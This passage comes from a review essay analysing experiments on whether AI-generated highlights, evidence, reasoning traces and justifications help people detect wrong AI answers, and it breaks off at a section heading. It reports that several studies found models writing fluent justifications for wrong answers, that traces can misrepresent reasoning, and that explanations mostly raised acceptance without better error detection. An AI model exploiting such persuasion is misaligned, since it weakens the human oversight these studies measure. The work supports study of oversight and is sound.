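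Prior belief explained only 3 to 5%. Asked where in the body the longest bone is found, the system answered "femur". People who knew that the femur is the longest bone accepted this, although it names the bone, not its location.

These categories come from one person's reading of the questions, and the workers did not explain their verdicts, so the percentages are rough. But the examples show two ways a reader can miss an error even with the passage available. To catch the error, a reader has to read to the end of the sentence in the National League case and notice that something is missing in the Saint Anthony case. The second is harder because no particular word is wrong.

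Some workers thought that highlighting would help. Among those who read the full passage and gave usable comments, 40% asked for it.

### Highlighting text that people can already see

Eisenstein and colleagues built a system whose highlights show the text it answered from. A model first adds notes in square brackets to the passage, without seeing the question, so that each sentence makes sense by itself. It then selects the part of the annotated passage relevant to the question and answers from that part alone. For a question about who revived Eshmun, a figure in Phoenician myth, it selected a sentence about "the grieving goddess [Astarte]", which contains the answer only because of the bracketed note.

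The answering step sees none of the passage except the highlighted text, so the answer must come from that text or from what the model learned in training. In another of the paper's examples, the question is in which country a musician's troupe won a gold medal, and the highlighted sentence mentions the medal but no country. If the system names a country anyway, a reader can see that the highlighted text does not support it.

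The restriction makes the system less accurate when the evidence is scattered. On QuoRef, a set of questions that require working out what pronouns and descriptions refer to, the restricted system matched the reference answer exactly 68.2% of the time, compared with 80.4% for a version that could use the whole passage. On an easier set of questions, the difference was only one point.

To test whether the highlights helped people, the researchers took 470 QuoRef questions, half with wrong answers. Some raters saw the plain passage, some saw it with the selected text highlighted, and some saw both the highlight and the bracketed notes. Each question received 18 ratings in each condition. Raters with the plain passage took a median of 322 seconds to judge five answers. Those with the highlight were about 21 seconds faster, and those with the highlight and notes were about 36 seconds faster.

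Both formats also improved raters' accuracy by a small but statistically significant amount. For a rater who would judge 70% of answers correctly from the plain passage, the estimated effects would raise this to about 75% with the highlight and 73% with the highlight and notes. The two formats did not differ significantly in speed or accuracy, and the QED study likewise found no clear advantage for the richer format over plain highlighting.

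Eisenstein and colleagues report a single effect on accuracy for right and wrong answers combined, so the gain may not come entirely from raters getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If raters began by accepting too many answers, as they did in the QED study, becoming more suspicious of all answers would also have raised their accuracy. The wrong answers were probably difficult ones, since the researchers used only questions on which three versions of the system had agreed.

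In an experiment with a different kind of highlight, people became worse at catching errors. Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, had language models repeat a question with its key facts marked, then write a step-by-step solution that marked the same facts wherever it used them. Each fact appeared in the same colour in the question and the solution. The method, Highlighted Chain of Thought, made the models' answers more accurate on most tests. The researchers also tested whether the colours helped people check those answers.

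Sixty-three students each judged ten solutions to arithmetic problems or questions about a text. The solutions came from a pool of 120, half of them wrong. Some students saw the colours, and the others saw the same words without them. All had two minutes per solution and could not use scratch paper. The table gives the results, with d′ and accuracy calculated from the two rates.

| | Plain text | With highlights |
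|---|---|---|
| Average time per solution | 62 seconds | 47 seconds |
| Right answers accepted | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 72.2% | 54.8% |
| d′ | 1.39 | 1.14 |
| Accuracy, half the answers wrong | 75.5% | 69.7% |
| Accuracy, one in ten wrong | 78.2% | 81.5% |

Students with highlights were about a quarter faster. Most of the change in their verdicts came from a shift in how often they accepted answers overall, but they also got somewhat worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

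Whether the highlights raise accuracy depends on how often the model is wrong. They add 5.7 percentage points on right answers and take away 17.4 on wrong ones. If e is the share of wrong answers, the two effects balance when

(1 − e) × 5.7 = e × 17.4

which gives an e of about 25%. Below that error rate the highlights raise overall accuracy, and above it they lower it. Nguyen and colleagues make a similar calculation for 17 sets of test questions and estimate an average gain of 3.3 points, because the models were right on most of them. For a set of spatial puzzles that the models often got wrong, the estimate is a loss.

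With one answer in ten wrong, students with highlights would wrongly reject about 51 fewer right answers per 1,000 answers and miss about 17 more errors. This gain in accuracy doesn't mean that they are checking better, since accepting every answer would score even higher. Highlights would leave them worse off if missing an error did more than about three times as much harm as rejecting a right answer.

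Even the benefit at error rates below 25% is doubtful. If the spreads in the paper are standard deviations between students, and the groups were about equal in size, the gain on right answers is smaller than its standard error and could easily be chance, while the loss on wrong answers is about 2.6 times its standard error. If highlights have no effect when the answer is right, they lower accuracy at every error rate.

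However, the researchers' handling of late answers may have exaggerated the harm. When a student ran out of time, they recorded a verdict of "incorrect", so a timeout on a wrong answer counted as a caught error. Students with plain text were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often. But even if the other group never ran out of time, the plain-text group would have had to do so in nearly 40% of its judgements of wrong answers for timeouts to explain the whole difference on those answers. That seems unlikely, because the average judgement took about half the time allowed.

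The solutions that fooled students suggest why the colours were misleading. One question asked how many field goals a player kicked in the fourth quarter of an American football game. The model highlighted two, of 46 and 19 yards, and answered "two". The passage also mentioned a third, of 37 yards, which the model had missed and so had not highlighted. In an arithmetic problem, the model copied and highlighted the right numbers, then multiplied 17 by 241 and got 4,100 instead of 4,097. In both cases, the highlights marked facts the model had copied correctly, and the mistake was elsewhere.

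A model that highlights its own work will tend to leave out whatever it overlooked, whereas the QED annotators knew which answers were wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues' highlights also came from a model, but they marked the evidence for an answer, so a reader could compare the answer with that evidence. The colours in Highlighted Chain of Thought mostly showed that a number or phrase in the solution also appeared in the question, which is easy to check and usually true even when the answer is wrong.

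Pafla and colleagues found a similar problem with highlights made by people. Participants who saw no explanation scored higher than those who saw human highlights, though no difference between the conditions was significant. The human highlights beside wrong answers came from people who had made the same mistake and marked whatever seemed to support it. Participants who trusted the AI less tended to score higher, as one would expect when half of the answers are wrong.

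### Evidence together with a model's explanation

A fact-checking system can show users the documents it found, its own account of them, or both. Si and colleagues (2024) compared retrieved passages with explanations written by a language model. Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, list that experiment among those in which explanations led people to rely too much on the AI. To reduce this overreliance, Si and colleagues had the model argue both that a claim was true and that it was false, an approach other researchers have tried on exam problems. Warren and colleagues interpret the results as a sign that contrasting information can make people more critical of AI predictions.

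In their own study, Warren and colleagues gave everyone access to the evidence and varied the explanation. They showed 208 crowd workers eight claims from professional fact-checking websites. Each claim came with an AI's verdict of true or false, its certainty as a percentage, and two boxes that opened to show the documents it had used. Four of the eight verdicts were wrong. Participants had five minutes to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

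A third of the participants saw only the AI's verdict and its certainty percentage. Another third also got a verdict explanation, which quoted or summarized the evidence behind the verdict. The last third instead got an uncertainty explanation, which showed where the documents agreed or conflicted with the claim and how this affected the AI's certainty. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as went into building it. The AI's verdict was "false", with 31% certainty. According to a document quoted in the verdict explanation, a windmill on a good site could generate that much energy within three years.

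The researchers expected uncertainty explanations to reduce overreliance, but the differences were small.

| | No explanation | Verdict explanation | Uncertainty explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts used | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Wrong verdicts used | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| d′ (calculated) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| Participants who opened both documents for every claim | 83% | 57% | 55% |

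Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, which includes the published version of the study, reports no significant difference in the use of wrong verdicts (p = 0.307). The calculated values of d′ are nearly identical. People used the AI's verdicts slightly more with verdict explanations and slightly less with uncertainty explanations, whether the verdicts were right or wrong, which is consistent with a small shift in acceptance. Each person saw only four wrong verdicts, so the study could have missed a modest effect. The only alternative to using a verdict was "do more research", so people who thought the AI was probably right but wanted another source were counted as rejecting its verdict.

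Participants without an explanation were much more likely to open every document, but those with explanations caught about as many errors. This may be because the explanations quoted the evidence, so people who read them were also reading parts of the documents. The researchers had also lightly edited the explanations for structure and completeness. Some participants used the explanations and documents together, and one wrote that "by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic". Warren and colleagues suggest that explanations built around evidence may be less misleading than the freer summaries in earlier studies. They also warn that an explanation could mislead by quoting selectively, especially when the documents are too long to check.

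The certainty percentage had a larger effect than either explanation, although the AI was designed to be wrong as often when its certainty was high as when it was low. Participants used 62.6% of its high-certainty verdicts and 46.5% of its low-certainty ones. Following the confidence figures made people more accurate in González and colleagues' experiment, where the figures were calibrated, but people can't tell from a figure alone whether it is calibrated.

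The study can't show how much the evidence itself helped, because every participant had it. Participants named it as a basis for 67.8% of their decisions, more often than anything else on the screen. The researchers' trial runs also suggest that it attracts attention strongly. When the researchers at first asked whether each claim was true and set no time limit, people read the documents, made up their own minds and largely ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the question and added the time limit so that participants would consider the AI's output.

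### Citations and whether people open them

A citation gives readers evidence only if they open it. In Warren and colleagues' study, the documents were one click away on the same page, and all but three of the 208 participants opened at least one. Readers click on links to outside pages much less often. Warren and colleagues describe a question-answering experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025) in which participants clicked on one or more sources only 22 to 28% of the time, and an earlier study with health questions in which they did so about 7% of the time.

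Kim and colleagues still found less overreliance when answers came with sources. Warren and colleagues think this may have had more to do with the sources' credibility than with their contents, since most people never opened them. The experimenters had also made sure the linked pages were accurate, whereas language models sometimes invent references or cite pages that do not support what they have written. People who trust a respectable name without clicking would be reassured by those citations too.

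Hiding the names of sources does not solve the problem. Warren and colleagues left them out so that participants would judge the documents by their contents, but many participants complained that they could not fully trust unnamed evidence. Some tried to guess its quality from its format, its language and, most often, whether it contained statistics. One said they usually sided with the AI if the evidence had "actual numbers and data from respectable sources", although nothing on the screen identified a source.

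### New evidence compared with highlighting

González and colleagues suggest that their explanations worked because they gave people new information. A Wikipedia passage supplies facts that most readers don't have, whereas someone judging whether a film review is positive can already see the words that highlights mark. The results are broadly consistent with this. A spoken sentence of new evidence raised accuracy by 7.5 points compared with showing the confidence figure. In the QED study, where raters already had the passage, highlighting a sentence raised accuracy by 2.2 points. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, where the colours added no information, accuracy fell by almost six points.

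The comparison is loose because the studies chose their wrong answers differently, and González and colleagues removed right answers that had poor evidence. A better test would use the same questions to compare no passage, a plain passage and a highlighted one. González and colleagues did not test a highlighted passage, and the highlighting experiments gave every participant the text.

Highlighting can still help when the text is long and the highlight leads to the sentence that settles the question. The QuoRef passages averaged almost 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a highlight could save readers the effort of finding the relevant part. In the National League example, highlighting the words "15 teams in each league" would probably have exposed the error, but a system that had answered 30 would be more likely to highlight the 30. In the Saint Anthony example, there was nothing useful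 to highlight because the passage contained no evidence about adoptive parents.

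## Written justifications and reasoning traces: experiments in which the reader cannot check the answer

Chatbots often show a paragraph supporting their answer, or the steps the model wrote before answering, instead of a passage to check the answer against. In most experiments, people who saw such text agreed with the AI more often. It is less clear whether they also got better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, and the best results come from problems that a careful reader could partly check.

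### More agreement without more accuracy

Researchers had often reported that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI in those studies was usually far better at the task than the people it advised. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were 51.1% accurate alone and 74.6% accurate with the AI's help, while the AI alone was 87.0% accurate. With an AI that good, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, even an explanation they don't understand.

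Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI did about equally well, and recruited 1,626 crowd workers. In two of the tasks, workers judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, with highlights as explanations. The third used logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), an American entrance exam. Each question had four options and required careful reasoning but no knowledge of law. The AI got 65% of these questions right, and people working alone got 67% right in a pilot study.

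The LSAT explanations were one- or two-sentence justifications written by people. For the correct option, one of the researchers shortened the explanation in a commercial preparation book. The book did not defend the wrong options, so the researchers made up an argument for each in the same style. When the AI recommended a wrong option, workers who saw explanations read a plausible argument for it.

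On all three tasks, workers who saw explanations were no more accurate than workers who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. On the LSAT questions and the beer reviews, explaining the recommended answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, however, when the AI was wrong, workers who saw the explanation were 5 points more accurate than those who saw only the answer and confidence. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on those reviews by themselves, and workers learned the correct answer after each item, so they may have discovered early that the AI made obvious mistakes.

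The researchers also tried explaining the AI's two most likely answers whenever its confidence was low. Workers then agreed less often with its uncertain recommendations, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. On an LSAT question, a worker who rejects the AI's answer still has to find the right one among the other three.

### Exam problems that readers could not solve

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) wanted problems that participants could not solve at all, so that they would have to rely on the explanation. LSAT questions do not meet this condition, because anyone with enough patience could in principle work them out. They instead gave high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The participants knew enough of these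 subjects to follow an explanation, but mostly not enough to find the answer.

Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes a long reasoning trace before it answers. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the other four at random from a larger set. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct verdict on top of their basic pay. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

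- the problem and the answer only
- the answer with R1's full reasoning trace
- the answer with a summary of the trace by another model, which is close to what several AI companies show their users
- the answer with a justification, in which a model argued that the answer was right
- the answer with arguments for and against it, both by the same model

One of the problems was to integrate x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2. R1 correctly answered π²/4 − 2. Its trace is a long run of symbols in which the same rule appears several times, with occasional checks of whether it applies. The justification is a tidy derivation. The two-sided version has a shorter derivation, followed by a list of mistakes that could have led to a different result, such as treating an even function as odd. R1 had made none of them, so the case against its correct answer was entirely hypothetical. If a model can identify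 an actual error when an answer is wrong, a reader might notice the difference between a specific objection and a vague one.

The researchers did not tell the models that wrote these texts whether R1's answer was right. For the one-sided justification, they instructed the model to explain why the answer was correct, and it did so even when the answer was wrong.

| | Answer only | Reasoning trace | Summary of trace | Justification | Arguments for and against |
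|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 60.4% | 75.0% | 66.0% | 74.0% | 67.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 54.2% | 54.0% | 51.0% | 58.0% | 46.9% |
| Accuracy | 53.1% | 60.5% | 57.5% | 58.0% | 60.4% |
| d′ (calculated) | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Cut-off, in standard deviations from the midpoint towards acceptance (calculated) | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.19 |

People who saw only the answer were barely better than chance at judging whether it was correct. Explanations raised accuracy by 4 to 7 points, but every group accepted nearly half or more of the wrong answers.

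In Palod and colleagues' table, discrimination between right and wrong answers (d′) was higher with every kind of explanation than with the answer alone, and as high with traces as with arguments for and against. These results do not support their conclusions that traces and justifications are "persuasive but not informative" and that only the two-sided arguments improved discrimination. People who saw the summaries also accepted more right answers (66.0% against 60.4%) and fewer wrong ones (51.0% against 54.2%) than people who saw just the answer. The paper wrongly describes the two-sided condition as the only one with this effect.

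Traces lowered people's cut-off for accepting an answer, right or wrong, by about 0.2 standard deviations, while two-sided arguments left it almost unchanged. With the answer-only group's cut-off, people shown traces would have accepted about 68% of the right answers and 46% of the wrong ones, nearly the same as people shown two-sided arguments. Where missing an error is worse than rejecting a right answer, two-sided arguments would still be the better choice, because they did not make people more accepting.

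The paper defines "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. This share was 47.3% for people who saw only the answer and between 40.9% and 43.9% for everyone else, which contradicts the paper's statement that traces and justifications increased false trust compared with no explanation.

### How much the exam experiment can establish

Each condition produced only about 100 judgements of wrong answers. The answer-only and two-sided groups differed by seven judgements on these answers (52 out of 96 against 45 out of 96). Even if every judgement were independent, each d′ in the table would have a standard error of about 0.18. The largest improvement over the answer alone, 0.42 for traces, would be about 1.6 times its own standard error. The results are too imprecise to rank the four kinds of explanation, and they leave some doubt about whether any of them improved discrimination.

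Palod and colleagues also ran a regression that accounts for differences between participants and problems. In this analysis, people accepted more wrong answers with one-sided justifications than with two-sided arguments (p = 0.017), and they were more accurate with two-sided arguments than with the answer alone (p = 0.032). The rate at which they accepted wrong answers with two-sided arguments did not differ significantly from the rate with the answer alone (p = 0.156) or with the traces (p = 0.139).

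These two p-values are probably too small. Allowing for repeated judgements by the same people normally widens the margins of error, but the regression's margins are a fifth to a quarter narrower than they would be if all the judgements were independent. In the paper's simpler comparison, the accuracy gain from two-sided arguments over the answer alone could be anywhere from −2.6 to 17.0 points.

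Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or could not solve the problem. The problems they could not solve come closest to a non-expert overseer's situation. On these, accuracy was 46.7% with the answer alone, 51.2% with a justification, 56.7% with two-sided arguments, 57.0% with a summary and 58.9% with a trace. Two-sided arguments gave the highest accuracy only on problems that participants thought they might solve with more time, where accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.7% with a trace and 47.4% with the answer alone.

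When participants said they knew the solution immediately, they were 80.0% accurate with the answer alone, but 63.6% accurate with a trace and 61.5% with two-sided arguments. Explanations may have led some of them to abandon a correct judgement, but these percentages come from few cases, and each group contained different people.

### Which explanations felt helpful

After each verdict, participants who had seen an explanation said whether it had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the justifications, 72.4% of the two-sided arguments, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the traces. The justifications were rated highest even though they came from a model that had played no part in producing the answer. Only the traces were written by the answering model as it worked out its answer, though traces can also misrepresent how a model reached its answer.

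Finding a trace helpful was a poor sign that the answer was right. According to counts reconstructed from the published percentages, people accepted 43 of the 51 wrong answers whose traces they found helpful (84%) and 55 of the 62 right ones (89%). When they did not find the trace helpful, they accepted 11 of 49 wrong answers (22%) and 20 of 38 right ones (53%). Almost all of this group's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones therefore came from cases with traces they did not find helpful. The pattern was reversed for two-sided arguments. People accepted 73% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones when they found the arguments helpful, and about half of each when they did not.

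The direction of cause is uncertain because participants rated the explanation after giving their verdict. Someone who has just accepted an answer may be inclined to say the reasoning made sense.

Some text that looks like a reasoning trace is a justification in a different style. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), the full reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was too long for participants to read, so researchers had a model rewrite it as three reasons in support of the decision. They told the model to write a first-person narrative, "as if you are figuring things out in the moment". Showing people the AI's reasoning increased their trust and made them contribute less of what only they knew. The rewritten text would leave out any doubts or wrong turns in the original trace unless they happened to support the decision.

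### Factual questions, with and without sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations on questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They chose 12 questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong. For each question, they asked ChatGPT to explain why the right answer was correct and, separately, why the wrong answer was correct. It wrote a fluent paragraph for each.

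The 308 participants each answered eight questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Each saw some answers alone, some with an explanation, some with three links to sources, and some with both.

| | Answer only | Explanation | Sources | Explanation and sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
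| d′ (calculated) | −0.33 | −0.17 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

A negative d′ means that people accepted wrong answers more readily than right ones. They did so because the chosen questions had surprising true answers, which made Theta seem more believable when it was wrong.

Explanations mostly made participants more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Acceptance rose more for right answers, which moved d′ towards zero, but acceptance of wrong answers had less room to rise. Kim and colleagues report a significant difference between the effects on right and wrong answers for sources but not for explanations.

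Sources without an explanation reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 10 percentage points, to 68.2%. Adding an explanation raised it to 76.9%, reversing most of that reduction. People who had both were slightly less likely to click on a source than people who had only the links, though the difference was not quite significant. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source gave the correct answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not. Participants chose whether to click, so part of that gap may exist because more careful people were more likely to open a source.

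Participants rated responses as justifying their answers about equally well whether the answer was right (5.52 on a seven-point scale) or wrong (5.51). Explanations also made participants less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When the answer was wrong, they wanted to ask one 65.3% of the time if they saw the answer alone, but only 27.6% of the time if it came with an explanation. In ordinary use, asking a follow-up question is one of the few ways a non-expert can find an error, so this effect could matter as much as the increase in acceptance.

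Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In the Brazil example, Theta answered yes, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and South America's at about 430 million, or roughly half. Another explanation stated that skin contains more water than lungs but gave figures of 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones.

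The contradictions arose by chance and affected only three questions, so those questions may have been easier for other reasons. Still, the comparison fits the idea that an explanation helps when it contains something a reader can check. Most participants missed even these errors, although catching them required only a rough division or a comparison of two numbers.

### Making the explanations more persuasive

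If explanations work mainly by persuasion, a more persuasive one should lead to more agreement and more mistakes. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, predicted this before testing it with 320 people. Participants read a short table of facts about a person, such as study time, absences, age or education, and judged either whether a student would pass a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain income.

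Nobody can check such an answer by reasoning, because a student who looks certain to pass may have failed. All participants saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 68% of the time for students and about 74% for incomes. One group saw only the prediction. The others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The text appeared word by word to discourage skipping. Participants learned the true outcome after each of their 20 decisions.

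People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none. Persuasive explanations had a similar but weaker effect, which was not significant at the usual threshold. Agreement dropped again with the extreme style, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language suspicious. People shown that style also took much longer to decide, and their times varied widely. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups, contrary to the prediction that persuasion would lower it.

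People could have followed the AI more often here, whether it was right or wrong, without the effect being detected. If the AI is wrong 30% of the time, following it five percentage points more often in every case raises accuracy by only two points, which could easily go undetected with 80 people per group.

A later analysis, which Marusich and colleagues had not planned and treat as exploratory, suggests a slightly worse outcome. When they separated right predictions from wrong ones, much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions. At the AI's error rate, accuracy stays the same only if agreement with wrong predictions rises by about 2.3 times as many percentage points as agreement with right ones. If that happened here, the explanations made people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. The share of people who were more accurate than the AI was 30.0% with the prediction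 alone, 31.2% with neutral explanations, and 22.5% and 23.8% with the two persuasive styles, but this difference was not significant.

### Logic questions on which explanations helped

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a large benefit on the kind of question that Bansal and colleagues had used. They gave 80 university students in science and engineering ten LSAT questions, of which ChatGPT-5 had answered six correctly and four incorrectly. One group of 20 students saw only the AI's answer. The other three groups of 20 also saw either the model's explanations, explanations from Bansal and colleagues' study, or the AI's stated probability for each option.

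| | Answer only | Model's explanations | Expert explanations | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 62.5% | 89.2% | 68.3% | 55.0% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 27.5% | 47.5% | 36.2% | 35.0% |
| Accuracy | 48.5% | 72.5% | 55.5% | 47.0% |

The model's explanations raised both rates by at least 20 percentage points, which could not have happened if students were simply accepting the AI's answers more or less often. Students with these explanations were also the only group to do better than the AI, which was right on 60% of the questions.

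The second row counts students who rejected a wrong answer and then chose the right one. It leaves out those who swapped one wrong option for another, so it is not quite the error detection rate. Some of the gain may have come from explanations helping students who would have rejected the AI's answer anyway to find the correct one. That help is just as useful to a person working on a problem, but less useful to an overseer who only accepts or rejects answers.

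Unusually, the model's explanations covered all four options. The researchers had asked ChatGPT-5 to describe each option in one or two sentences, say how it related to the argument in the question, and state its confidence, and they showed the output unedited. A student whose AI recommended a wrong option could apparently read about the right one on the same screen, and compare both with a text that contained all the information needed to answer the question. The participants in Palod and colleagues' experiment had no such text, because a physics problem does not explain the physics needed to solve it.

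In this respect the LSAT explanations resemble arguments for and against an answer. Si and colleagues had tried such arguments in fact-checking, and debates between models extend the idea. The expert explanations, which argued for one option rather than covering them all, helped much less. But the two sets of explanations came from different writers and probably differed in quality, so the experiment can't show that covering every option made the difference.

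The size of the benefit is also uncertain. All 80 students judged the same four wrong answers, so a single explanation that happened to expose an error would have changed the result a lot. The paper also gives identical test statistics for accuracy and for the correction of wrong answers, which suggests that one set was copied by mistake. The 20-point gain in corrections is about 2.7 times its standard error, calculated from the percentages alone and assuming the judgements are independent.

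### The same study's visual puzzles

Cohen and colleagues found no such benefit when the task was visual. They gave 100 students puzzles that involved choosing which of eight panels completed a grid of shapes. Students without AI were 24.6% accurate. The groups with some form of AI help were between 53.5% and 60.5% accurate and did not differ significantly from one another.

Students who read a model's explanation accepted 84.2% of its right answers but corrected only 16.2% of its wrong ones, the lowest correction rate of any group. Students who saw probabilities corrected 37.5% of the wrong answers. The overall difference in correction rates was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055), and the groups worked on partly different puzzles because the AI's answers came from two models.

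A smaller experiment with 27 students separated the effect of the answer from that of the explanation. Students first solved each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw a text or heatmap explanation. They could change their answer after each of the last two steps. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed after the answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale after the explanation. When the AI was wrong, students were right 33.7% of the time both before and after seeing its explanation.

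The researchers suggest that words suit a verbal problem better than a visual one, because the reader has to translate a sentence about shapes back into the picture. But the two tasks also differed in other ways. For the visual puzzles, the researchers asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to explain only the option it thought best, in three or four lines, while the explanations in the other task covered every option. One task also used an older model than the other.

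### Finding a mistake in a short trace

When a problem is short and needs no special knowledge, readers can check a reasoning trace line by line. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had 50 people look for errors in GPT-5's solutions to school arithmetic, logic puzzles and questions about a supplied text. The solutions averaged about four steps. The researchers planted one error in some of them, either a miscalculation or a false premise, and left the others correct.

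Every participant saw the same problem in six formats. With plain step-by-step reasoning, people found the faulty step 95.5% of the time and reported an error in a correct solution 7.7% of the time. When the model wrote a plan and then carried it out, they found the faulty step 57.1% of the time, with 19.2% false alarms. When it split the problem into smaller questions, they found 90.5% of the errors but had the most false alarms, at 20.8%.

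People's preferences did not match these results. The plan format got the most votes for overall favourite (26%), and the smaller questions got the most votes for locating errors and for critical evaluation. Lim and colleagues conclude that structure can make reasoning look easier to check without actually making it easier.

The exact percentages are uncertain because each person looked for errors in only one problem and judged each format once. For the questions about a text, the researchers could plant errors in only two of the six formats, so the formats were not all tested on the same mix of tasks. The participants also knew they were looking for a faulty step, which put them in a different frame of mind from someone who wants an answer.

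Readers cannot see a missing step on the page as they can a wrong one. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), an experiment with flawed chains of reasoning, found a low detection rate for errors of omission. One possible reason is that readers fill in the missing premise themselves, as they do in everyday argument. The experiment also found that the more people agreed with the model's verdict and trusted it, the less likely they were to notice that its reasoning was flawed.

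## Lay people and specialists: studies in medicine and at work

A specialist can often check an explanation that a lay reader has to take on trust, so the same explanation might help the specialist catch an error but mislead the lay reader. Researchers have tested this with skin photographs, drug choices, chest X-rays and birds. Subject knowledge seems to help, but most of the studies either gave the two groups different tasks or tested only one of them.

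### Lay people judging photographs of moles

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, ran one experiment with 623 lay people and another with 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026.

Each lay participant looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a nevus, an ordinary mole. Beforehand, they studied a short guide to the warning signs, such as asymmetry and an irregular border. Half of the photographs showed melanomas. An image-recognition model gave a prediction for each photograph, and the researchers chose the photographs so that the model was right on 10 of the 12.

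All participants saw the model's prediction and its confidence. Some saw nothing else, while others also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the prediction, three similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a short written explanation. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, wrote the written explanations but did not make the diagnoses. The researchers gave it the photograph and the prediction, right or wrong, and told it to explain the reason for the prediction to a lay person. Its explanations were therefore justifications, like those in the exam experiments.

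The table shows how many percentage points people's accuracy changed once they had seen the AI's output.

| | Prediction only | Heat map | Similar photographs | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | +8.6 | +9.5 | +10.9 | +13.4 |
| AI wrong | −14.6 | −15.3 | −17.0 | −21.1 |
| All photographs | +4.8 | +5.5 | +6.3 | +7.7 |

Because there were only two possible diagnoses, anyone who disagreed with a wrong prediction was right. The changes in accuracy are therefore also changes in agreement with the AI. After people read a written explanation, their agreement rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and by 21.1 points when it was wrong.

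With all four kinds of output, people lost about 1.6 or 1.7 points when the AI's prediction was wrong for every point they gained when it was right. The written explanation made people agree with the AI more but didn't improve that ratio, which suggests that it made them more willing to accept predictions without helping them judge which ones were right.

Accuracy with the written explanation differed from accuracy with the bare prediction by 4.8 points when the AI was right (p = 0.183) and by 6.5 points when it was wrong (p = 0.108). Neither difference is significant on its own. But if written explanations make people follow the AI more, accuracy should rise when the AI is right and fall when it is wrong. The test of both changes together is significant (p = 0.032).

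### Why average accuracy still rose

Wrong predictions did more damage than right ones did good, but there were five times as many right ones. For people with written explanations, the average change was

(10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) / 12 ≈ +7.7 points

At this error rate, for every 1,000 photographs, showing people a written explanation instead of the prediction alone would lead them to make about 40 more correct judgements when the AI was right and miss about 11 more errors. The explanation would stop raising average accuracy if the AI were wrong more than about 42% of the time. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the average rose because the team had been able to train very good models.

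The average gain from the AI's help came mostly from fewer false alarms. Across all four kinds of output, accuracy rose by 11.1 points on harmless moles but by a negligible 0.5 on melanomas. Most moles outside the experiment are harmless, so fewer false alarms would raise overall accuracy even more there, but a missed melanoma can be fatal.

### Explanations that were true of the photograph

Three dermatologists rated how correct and how informative each explanation was. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, written explanations still raised lay people's accuracy by roughly 9 points more than similar photographs did and roughly 12 points more than heat maps, so even poor text evidently persuaded people.

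The written explanations rarely mentioned features that were not in the photograph. More often, they applied a vague criterion to a feature that was only partly there. In one case, the AI had mistaken an atypical mole for a melanoma, and the explanation cited the mole's asymmetry. A lay reader who checked the photograph would have found that the explanation seemed to fit. To recognize the error, the reader had to know that atypical moles can be asymmetrical too.

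When the AI was wrong, lay people's confidence also predicted their accuracy less well if they had read a written explanation than if they had seen another kind of output. This matters because someone who feels unsure about a mole may still ask a doctor.

### Physicians on a harder task

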